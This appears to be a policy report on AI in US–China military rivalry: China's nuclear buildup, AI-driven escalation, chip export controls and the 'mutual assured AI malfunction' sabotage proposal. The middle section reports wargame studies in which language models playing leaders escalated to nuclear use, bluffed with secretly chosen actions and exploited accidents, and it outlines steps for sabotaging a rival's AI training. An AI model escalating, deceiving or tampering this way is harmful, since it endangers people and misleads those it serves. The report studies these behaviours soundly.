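Zhang (2026) gives a more political explanation in *China's Nuclear Buildup*. He uses Chinese sources to argue that the size and shape of China's nuclear force have depended on which country its leaders see as their main adversary, once the Soviet Union and now the United States. This explanation is compatible with fear about the force's survival, since American tracking matters more to leaders who expect an American attack. It also suggests that reassurance about one technology would not stop the build-up while the rivalry continues.

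Many in Washington instead suspect that China wants to match the American arsenal, which would give it more freedom to threaten its neighbours. The low-yield warheads and the DF-26 partly fit this suspicion, but the number of Chinese warheads does not yet fit it well. Even the 1,500 warheads in the Pentagon's highest projection, which it no longer repeats, would be about 40 per cent of the current American total. China also seems to have put fewer warheads on each missile than it could.

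China's fear for the survival of its forces, including its fear of missile defences, is probably the largest single reason for the silos and the warning system, though the evidence can't rule out a mainly political motive. AI may matter more to China's next decisions, such as whether to fill the silos, keep warheads on its missiles in peacetime or rely on launch on warning. A larger force could make Chinese leaders calmer in a crisis, as Schelling's example of 400 missiles suggests. It would also give the United States a reason to take more warheads out of storage to cover the new targets, and China would have to take those warheads into account too.

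## Could AI make a crisis escalate faster?

AI could make a US–China crisis escalate faster by speeding up military staff work on both sides and by letting machines react to each other before people can intervene. Nobody knows how likely this is, because the two countries have not come close to fighting since they adopted these tools. Language models playing national leaders have often used nuclear weapons in simulations, but their behaviour depends heavily on their instructions. AI could also calm a crisis by giving leaders better information. Governments have so far reacted fairly mildly when rivals destroyed their drones.

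### Less time to decide

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided over the South China Sea, about 110 kilometres from China's Hainan Island. The fighter's pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days, until Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" about the pilot and the landing. Both governments needed time to find out what had happened and to agree on wording they could defend at home.

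After a similar collision today, software at the American headquarters in Hawaii could list the nearest Chinese ships within minutes, propose sending a destroyer to protect the crew and draft the orders. Chinese commanders would see the destroyer turn towards Hainan and might receive equally fast advice to block it. The two navies could be facing each other before either government knew the crew was alive. First reports in a crisis are often wrong, and faster staff work lets commanders act on them sooner.

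Some military writers expect machines to take over such decisions entirely. In 2017 John Allen, a retired American general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, popularized the word "hyperwar" for fighting in which machines do nearly all the observing, deciding and acting. Chen Hanghui, a scholar at a PLA academy, had already described a battlefield "singularity", the point at which human minds can no longer keep up with machine combat. If they are right, a force that keeps people in every decision will lose to one that doesn't, so both sides will be tempted to let machines decide.

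Both ideas fit the defence of a ship against missiles, which navies have partly automated for decades, much better than they fit a political crisis. A destroyer still needs most of a day to sail 1,000 kilometres, and a president can usually wait for better information. Waiting is dangerous mainly when the opponent could destroy one's forces in the meantime. Schelling worried about surprise attack for this reason long before AI.

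AI can also give people more time. If a missile will arrive in ten minutes and a crew needs six to identify it, the captain has four minutes to decide. If software identifies it in one minute, the captain has nine. But armed forces may act sooner instead of taking the extra time to decide. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite reports that in the war with Iran, Maven brought senior commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days, and American forces used the time saved to strike faster.

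### When machines react to each other

An American drone boat might one day survey the water near Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China controls and the Philippines claims. Its software keeps it at least 500 metres from other vessels. A Chinese drone boat has instructions to stay within 300 metres of any intruder. The American boat speeds up to widen the gap, and the Chinese boat speeds up to close it. The American software classifies the fast approach as a possible attack and jams the other boat's radio. The Chinese software treats jamming as hostile and calls in armed drones.

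Each rule is sensible by itself, and no programmer intended the result. Testing would probably not reveal the problem, because neither navy has the other's software.

The usual precedent is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to American regulators, a program at an investment firm began selling $4.1 billion of stock-market futures and sold faster whenever trading volume rose. Other firms' programs bought the futures and resold them to each other, trading 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. Their trading raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster. The futures lost more than 5 per cent of their value in about five minutes, then recovered after the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds.

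Comparing a clash at sea to a market crash exaggerates how fast the clash would unfold. Prices can collapse in seconds because nothing physical has to move, but drone boats have to cross the water and eventually run out of fuel and ammunition. Trading programs also all connect to the same market, while rival navies meet only in certain places. Cyber operations are a closer match, since programs can attack and respond at computer speed.

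In other ways, escalation is harder to stop or reverse in war than in a market. The exchange could halt every trader at once, and American exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Nobody can pause both navies or undo a sinking, and a force that pauses alone may lose its boats. A navy can accept that loss more easily if the boats are cheap, so it could require human approval before a drone boat uses force. That rule would be much harder to accept for the missile defences of a ship with 300 people aboard.

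### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system classified a British jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot's crew had seconds to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

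Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, could start a fight in the Taiwan Strait. If software wrongly marked three small Chinese fishing boats near an American aircraft carrier as carrying explosives, an officer with two minutes to decide might trust it and approve an attack.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame about a similar crisis, played by 214 national security experts in 48 teams. A player briefing from the Hoover Institution (2023) set the game in 2026, after a large Chinese bomber flight near Taiwan and a US promise of new weapons for the island. Each team advised the president on how an American carrier group should deal with a crowd of Chinese militia boats and whether to use a new AI weapon. In the second half of the game, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members.

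Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was less accurate, and also varied how well its crew had been trained. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices. This is worrying because people should rely less on a less accurate weapon. However, a game with 48 teams could have missed a moderate effect.

Kahn and colleagues tested individual decisions more directly. They showed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to say whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

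| Share of easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

When the AI was wrong, the estimated error rate was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment could not establish this. Participants who rejected correct advice may have done so because they were confident in their own answers, not because they distrusted AI.

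*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found a similar result in a more realistic experiment, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the software's advice, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. They were less averse to the advice when it came with an explanation.

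These results suggest that people are less likely to obey machines blindly than critics fear. But participants in an experiment do not face hundreds of waiting targets or a superior demanding speed. Kahn and colleagues also warn that official procedures may tell soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy justifies. They think this matters for understanding Lavender, Israeli software that identified suspected militants in Gaza. Early reports blamed operators who approved its suggestions within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong and point instead to the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. Commanders who accept a confidence level also accept an error rate, and a sceptical operator can do little to change it.

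### When each side's software reads the other's moves

Software that interprets an opponent's behaviour can misclassify a reaction as a plan. Suppose China begins a large exercise around Taiwan, and an American model puts the chance of an invasion at 1 per cent. Satellites then detect extra medical supplies near the ports. The model assumes this is five times as likely before an invasion as before an exercise, so its estimate rises to about 5 per cent, and American commanders move aircraft away from exposed bases.

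A Chinese model classifies this as preparation for an attack, so the PLA moves its missile launchers into hiding. If the American model counts that move as new evidence, as strong as the earlier evidence, its estimate of the chance that Beijing plans to invade rises to 20 per cent. Another such round raises it to 56 per cent. But the later Chinese moves were responses to American ones, so they are weak evidence of whether Beijing had planned to invade.

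Human analysts have always made this mistake, but software could make it faster and attach a precise-looking number to it. A better model would give less weight to reactions, but it would first have to estimate what Chinese software had detected and how commanders had used the result. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* concludes that gaps in intelligence about an opponent's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only after fighting below the nuclear level has begun.

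Deception would add to the confusion. PLA units have asked for deepfake tools. A faked video of an American officer ordering an attack might enter the data that both sides' models use. The video might also fool an exhausted duty officer, but software could pass it on to many headquarters at once.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have tried to study escalation by having language models play governments. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early test in 2024. In each simulation, eight copies of one model played different countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack (Elbaum and Panter, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). The team tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, all of which are now obsolete. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and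 in rare cases as far as nuclear use.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as leaders of fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, every model predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and secretly chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one.

The newer models could bluff and build reputations, but they were no more peaceful. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for battlefield targets. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its violence only a quarter of the time. No model offered a concession, even when it was losing.

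Deadlines made the biggest difference to GPT-5.2. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 meant tactical nuclear use and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war.

| GPT-5.2's results | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0% | 75% |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Median of the highest level it reached | 175 | 900 |

This is some evidence that time pressure can make a cautious model aggressive. But Payne used different crises for the games with deadlines, so something else in those crises may have contributed.

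Payne also built accidents into the game by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive action, without the opponent being able to tell that it was unintended. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less aggressive choice. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents by letting the opponent think they were reckless. Payne set the probability of accidents, so the game can't be used to estimate how often they happen in real armed forces. But it shows how an accident can change one side's view of its enemy when only the enemy knows it was an accident.

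The largest recent test found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis questions, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. They recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

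The models also gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and something non-nuclear in others. Nuclear options made up about 31 per cent of the answers when the models were advising North Korea and 10 per cent when they were advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies. Models advising China, for example, sometimes cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

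### How much the instructions matter

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. When the models set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and also let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they could not say which difference from Payne's design mattered.

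Payne's games gave the models strong reasons to fight. Every game ended with a winner, and in one scenario a model played a rising power whose opportunity might not come again. A model that acts aggressively in such a role may be doing what the scenario calls for. By contrast, models chose "escalate" once in more than 700 decisions in the geopolitical scenarios of *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025).

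Small changes to a prompt's wording or language can greatly affect how far a model escalates. Elbaum and Panter reran a simplified version of Rivera's game with one small model. When they added fewer than 50 words asking it to think about de-escalation, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models faced the same final decision in different languages. Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

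Elbaum and Panter think such simple fixes weaken the case for restricting language models in national security work. But instructions can make a model more aggressive as well as calmer, and a hurried officer may write a poor one. The officer can also ask the same question repeatedly. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks ten times has an 89 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

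None of these experiments tested a system that a government uses in a crisis. A real system would have its own instructions and secret data, and staff would check its output. It would also advise a leader rather than act as one. An advisory role removes the danger of a chatbot launching missiles, but not the danger of it influencing which options a leader considers.

The reasons a model gives could make a harsh option sound mild. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with American graduate students in four crisis games, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan. The models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, but mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) warns that when planners use a model to imitate an enemy,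 the model can behave too rationally and leave out a leader's psychology or worries about staying in power.

People are not reliably calm either. The students in Solopova's games also escalated between rounds. In the Taiwan Strait game that Lamparth and colleagues ran, about 65 per cent of the expert teams that began cautiously turned aggressive in the second half, compared with about 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes another Taiwan Strait game in which the human team kept trying to escalate while the AI team played defensively. One game proves little, but it illustrates why models should be compared with people rather than with an ideal adviser.

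### Could faster analysis calm a crisis?

Leaders who don't know what an opponent's AI can do may well become more cautious. The arguments about escalation mostly assume that uncertainty makes leaders act rashly, an assumption that *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* questions. Good information can also show that there is no attack. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. Pakistan's air force tracked it and did not fire back. The missile carried no live warhead and killed nobody, which made restraint easier.

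AI could help in the same way after a collision near Hainan. It could quickly compare radar tracks and radio recordings, and show that the Chinese pilot had misjudged a turn rather than rammed the American plane on purpose. During an exercise around Taiwan, it could show that the PLA had not moved the fuel and ammunition it would need for a landing. This only helps if leaders believe the analysis. A government that the analysis blames might dismiss it as propaganda, so a working hotline would still matter.

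### Losing a drone instead of a crew

A government may find it easier to let an incident pass if nobody has died. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes but called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The World's *Ladder theory, part I* (2022) attributes the absence of a wider war to the aircraft being a drone. The United States did reportedly respond with a cyberattack.

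A similar case occurred in the South China Sea in December 2016, when a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines, within sight of the ship that operated it. Washington protested, and China returned the drone five days later. Seizing an American sailor would almost certainly have caused a much more serious dispute.

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this difference in wargames. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them all the same scenario, in which an aircraft was shot down (Military Times, *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?*, 2019). Three teams were told that the aircraft had a crew of four, and the others that it was a drone. He wrote in War on the Rocks that using drones could lead to less escalation than using crewed aircraft, and in *Wargame of Drones*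 (2022) he calls this "remote-controlled restraint". Seven teams are a very small sample, but their behaviour fits the real cases.

The same restraint may encourage governments to take more risks. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones can make force seem less risky to the country using them. If drones made confrontations five times as common but each one only a third as likely to escalate, the expected number of escalations would rise by about two-thirds. Nobody has good estimates of either effect for the United States and China.

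Most of the reassuring cases also involve unarmed drones gathering information. An American drone boat would have no crew to lose, but if it sank a Chinese coastguard ship, Beijing would be responding to the deaths of its sailors. If Washington blamed a software error, Chinese leaders would have to decide whether to believe it.

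## Can export controls or threats of sabotage hold back a rival's AI?

US export controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, but they have not kept American chips or capable models away from the PLA. They hinder the training of very large models most and the small models that steer drones least. A newer idea is to deter a rival from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage its data centres. Neither government has publicly adopted this idea, and sabotage could start a war.

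### Why chips are the choke point

Building a leading AI model takes data, skilled engineers, good algorithms and a lot of computing power. The first three are hard to keep from a rival, because engineers change jobs and publish their methods, and data is easy to copy. Computing power is easier to restrict because it depends on chips, which are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train AI models. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with equipment from ASML, a Dutch company that has no competitor for its most advanced machines.

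Because TSMC relies on American software and equipment, Washington can require a licence even for a chip that never enters the United States. It also persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. Some of the researchers Hatz reviewed compare chips with the uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb. But officials have far more trade to police with AI chips, because thousands of ordinary companies want them and few businesses need plutonium.

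The Pentagon's experience suggests that chips matter to armed forces. According to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, the staff of Project Maven soon found the Pentagon's ordinary computers completely unsuited to modern AI.

### The rules since October 2022

Earlier US controls mostly targeted particular buyers, such as the telecoms company Huawei. In October 2022 Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to all of China, partly because China's military-civil fusion makes it hard to tell civilian buyers from military ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China was using such chips to improve its autonomous military systems and to make military decisions faster and more accurate. The full rule in the Federal Register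 (2022) also mentioned radar, jamming and the design of nuclear weapons.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) traces how the rules have changed since then.

| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and H100, and machines for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Restricted the modified chips that Nvidia had been selling to China instead |
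| December 2024 | Added fast memory chips, more machines and 140 companies |
| January 2025 | Issued a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration never applied |
| April to August 2025 | Blocked the H20, a weaker chip made for China, then allowed it for 15 per cent of the proceeds |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case, for 25 per cent of the proceeds |
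| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres |

Nvidia's modified chips show how hard it is to define which chips to restrict. US officials score a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs each second by the number of bits in each number it processes. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600. Nvidia cut the data rate to 400, left the score unchanged, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It similarly modified the H100 to make the H800, which DeepSeek used to train its models.

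In 2023 US officials dropped the test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia designed the H20. It scores only about 2,400 on the export rules' measure of processing performance, but it has a lot of fast memory, which makes it good at running trained models.

The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) raised the limit for case-by-case review to 21,000. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times the H20's score. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score around 36,000 or more, so they remain off limits. The seller must certify that China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers do, that the sale will not delay American orders, that it complies with the rules against military use, and that the buyer will keep unauthorized users out.

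For months after Washington approved the H200, hardly any reached China. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had sold none there by late February (*Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). James (2026) reported in August that Beijing was letting in limited numbers (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Betz (2026) reported that Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed chips in November, after selling $2.4 billion of them in one quarter, or about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each (*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Nvidia's chief executive gave no reason for stopping, according to The Express Tribune (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that another 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong that month awaiting Beijing's approval.

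### What PLA units have asked for

CSET researchers have found hundreds of PLA requests from 2023 to 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes several. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics using language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. In July 2024, another unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide V100 or A100 chips.

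Other units wanted Chinese models trained on American chips. One asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of uncrewed vehicles. A unit in Anhui province requested a cyberwarfare training range that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, found Nvidia's A100 chip in 177 PLA procurement records. Its researcher John Costello reported that military buyers used shell companies and that some servers sold as Chinese contained American chips.

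None of these researchers can say how many American chips the PLA has. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo replied that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than the documents mention, according to *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* in Tom's Hardware.

Rizzo's point applies well to training but poorly to military use, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. By DeepSeek's own figures, training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, so 16 similar chips would have needed about 20 years. One of the models the PLA laboratory wanted has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In its usual form it takes up about 140 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can run it and 16 can run eight copies.

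The PLA therefore has little need to train a leading model itself as long as Chinese companies do so and let it use the results. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing those companies would also slow the PLA. The terms for the H200 are weak in this respect, because Alibaba could keep every chip away from the military and still publish a model that the PLA downloads. The US government has linked Alibaba and Tencent, two of the approved buyers, to the PLA.

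### How much have the controls slowed China?

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, and that the American chips would be better on average. Chinese companies rent American chips abroad, and in autumn 2026 they reportedly ordered up to three million of a new Nvidia workstation chip that may fall just outside the controls. They would have less reason to do this if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. WireScreen's records include failed military tenders and supplier shortages, which suggests some PLA units had to wait or accept something worse.

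The American lead in total chips may matter less than it seems. CSIS's analysts argue that China needs only one company with enough chips in one place to match the best American models. They think China already has enough for a training run as large as the biggest American ones, which use roughly 100,000 chips. But a company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments before a large training run and serve fewer users afterwards. Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind American ones despite the controls, and although nobody can test this, they might have caught up entirely if the controls had not existed.

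Many military uses of AI need little computing power. Engineers can train a drone's small model on a modest number of older chips, so controls on the best chips do almost nothing to prevent this. The controls matter more for planning a campaign or finding flaws in software, where a stronger model can be much more useful. CSET's earlier study *Silicon Twist* warned that even an embargo on AI chip exports to all of China might have serious limitations and could harm American interests.

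Supporters reply that the controls don't have to work perfectly and, unlike a treaty, don't depend on China keeping its word. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that Washington should deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access as broadly as possible while it still has an advantage, though they admit that enforcement has gaps.

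### Smuggled chips and rented ones

China can get around export controls by smuggling in chips or by using chips located abroad. In October 2026 an Israeli security company reportedly found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips in the networks of China Telecom, a state-owned company. That is a tiny number, but it includes only the chips that one company could see from outside.

Renting has probably provided far more computing power. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, reportedly supplied $7.5 billion worth of Blackwell chips to data centres in Southeast Asia that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent used. An engineer in China can send data to a computer in Malaysia and download the finished model without any chips crossing the border. The existing controls did not clearly forbid this. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot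 of using restricted chips in Thailand, probably to train its models.

Washington responded on 16 November with a rule on foreign data centres. Data centres anywhere will need a US licence to provide large amounts of computing power from advanced chips to companies based in China, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies that meet certain reporting requirements don't need licences for those five countries.

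The rule closes a large gap, but it depends on data centres to find out who owns their customers, and customers can lie. It also can't take back the models that Chinese companies have already trained abroad.

US controls on AI models themselves have not lasted. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic considered the order so broad that it said it would switch the models off for everyone. Officials lifted the order a few weeks later. In November Washington also revoked a Biden-era rule, which it had never enforced, on exporting the files that contain advanced models.

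### Self-reliance and retaliation

Nvidia and other critics argue that export controls push China to build its own chip industry, and that Washington will then have nothing left to deny it. China has invested heavily in that industry. It requires companies that build or expand chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers, and the memory-chip maker CXMT raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange in July 2026.

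In 2014, eight years before the broad US export controls, Beijing set a goal of leading the world in chips by 2030. When Washington later allowed sales of the H20 and H200, Beijing restricted imports of both to keep customers for Huawei and other Chinese companies. Beijing kept pursuing self-reliance even when the controls loosened, which suggests they were not its main reason for doing so. The controls have probably still made Chinese companies more willing to buy Chinese chips, because those companies now know that American supplies can stop overnight.

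Selling more chips might therefore do less to keep China dependent than Nvidia hopes, and it would give Chinese companies better hardware while Huawei can't make enough. The controls could also weaken deterrence over Taiwan, because if China can't buy TSMC's best chips, it has less to lose from a war that wrecks TSMC's factories. That effect is probably small compared with the other harm a war would do.

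China's strongest reply has been to restrict materials that American industry needs. It produces around nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which go into missiles, fighter jets and the electric motors of small drones. In October 2025 Beijing announced that it would require licences to export additional rare earths and related technology, along with industrial diamonds and some battery materials. Foreign buyers would have to tell the Chinese government what they planned to make, which could reveal much about American weapons.

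The pressure worked, at least in part. In November 2025 Washington suspended a new rule that would have extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted Chinese companies. In return, Beijing suspended its new licensing system for a year. Washington's suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. The Congressional Research Service reports that Chinese officials still slowed exports of the restricted goods before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Some former US officials objected that Washington had previously refused to trade away security controls.

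In October 2026 Beijing announced controls that would add 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of prohibited or restricted exports. According to the Congressional Research Service, these technologies include large AI models, AI agents and some methods of designing AI and memory chips. The immediate harm to the United States would probably be small, since American companies could keep using the Chinese models they have already downloaded. But the controls could let Beijing withhold future models, and they give Chinese negotiators something else to trade.

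Beijing called the November rule on data centres "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Such statements are routine, so they are weak evidence of how hostile Chinese leaders have become. China's limits on rare earth exports are better evidence, because they also cost Chinese exporters money. An American planner who wants thousands of cheap drones near Taiwan now has to find magnets that Beijing can't withhold.

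### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Export controls can keep a rival behind in AI, but they can't stop it from continuing development. The March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* considers what a state might do if it feared permanently losing the competition over superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

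The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argued that a country with sole control of superintelligent AI could dominate the others, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Because either outcome would threaten its rivals, they would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have little reason to try. The paper called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, and claimed that it already described the position of the leading AI powers.

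They expected a rival to begin quietly and escalate only if it had to:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training, so that the model turns out worse than it should and its developers may not know why.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre. The authors thought this would probably be unnecessary.
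5. The rival threatens other things the country values, which could mean a wider war.

The authors did not think a government could protect itself by burying its data centres. Construction would take several times as long, cooling would be difficult, and hackers could still get in.

For the arrangement to be stable, they wrote, both governments must understand which actions would provoke which responses. Each must see enough of the other's work to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI services, and must leave those services alone. Each also needs reliable ways to disrupt the other's projects, especially by cyberattack. The largest data centres should be far from cities, so that an attack kills few people. The paper also supports controls to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and smaller hostile states, which might not respond to deterrence.

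### Would the threat work?

The argument assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. Others expect spies to copy any breakthrough quickly. If either view is right, an attack on a data centre would risk war to prevent a rival's lead that a state could survive. But leaders might act on their fear of being dominated even if it is mistaken.

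Critics also doubt that anyone can say when a project has gone too far, because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied later in 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They suggested drawing the line at AI that carries out AI research by itself, with each model building a better successor. That is clearer than "dominance", but companies are already approaching it gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may have begun, since AI programs do much of the work of AI engineering. A government would have to set a threshold, such as AI doing 90 per cent of the research, and then measure that share inside a rival's company.

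Measuring a rival's AI progress would be very difficult. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that the paper relied too much on things a spy can count, such as chips and buildings. An important advance may be a better algorithm, which satellite photographs would not show. DeepSeek's progress surprised many people in Washington, even though the company published its methods. A government could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one, and more aggressive spying to avoid these mistakes might look like preparation for sabotage.

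Hendrycks and Khoja replied that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge of a rival's projects. Leading projects involve large data centres and many employees, so spies have plenty of chances. A company that thinks it has a one-in-three chance of getting caught may still hold back. This argument is persuasive for a project with 100,000 chips in one place, but less so if the owner has divided the work among a dozen ordinary data centres, some in other countries. An attacker would then have to disable many sites at once or leave enough running for the project to continue. Dividing the work slows training, because the sites must exchange huge amounts of data, but better methods are reducing that delay.

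Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them and kept enriching uranium. AI projects could recover even faster because their owners keep copies of models and code in several places. If Chinese hackers could halt an American project for three months at a time, they would have to succeed four times a year to stop it completely. Each attack would also reveal a flaw that the company could then fix.

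Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington, argued in 2025 that this uncertainty makes mutual sabotage a poor basis for deterrence. Researchers at RAND worried that it would encourage governments to attack early. A country that is behind may strike while its spies still have access and its rival has few data centres. The leading country knows this and has reason to hide its work, scatter it and strike the other side's hackers first, which would weaken crisis stability.

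Hendrycks and his co-authors replied that they had not invented these incentives. They argued that governments will fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not anyone writes a strategy, so it is safer for them to discuss limits and responses in advance. This is a fair answer to critics who blame the paper for creating the danger, but a much weaker one to the objection that the threat might not work, because agreeing on how to respond to a project does not help anyone find it.

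### How it compares with nuclear deterrence

The name invites a comparison with mutual assured destruction, but the two arrangements differ on almost every point that made nuclear deterrence stable.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
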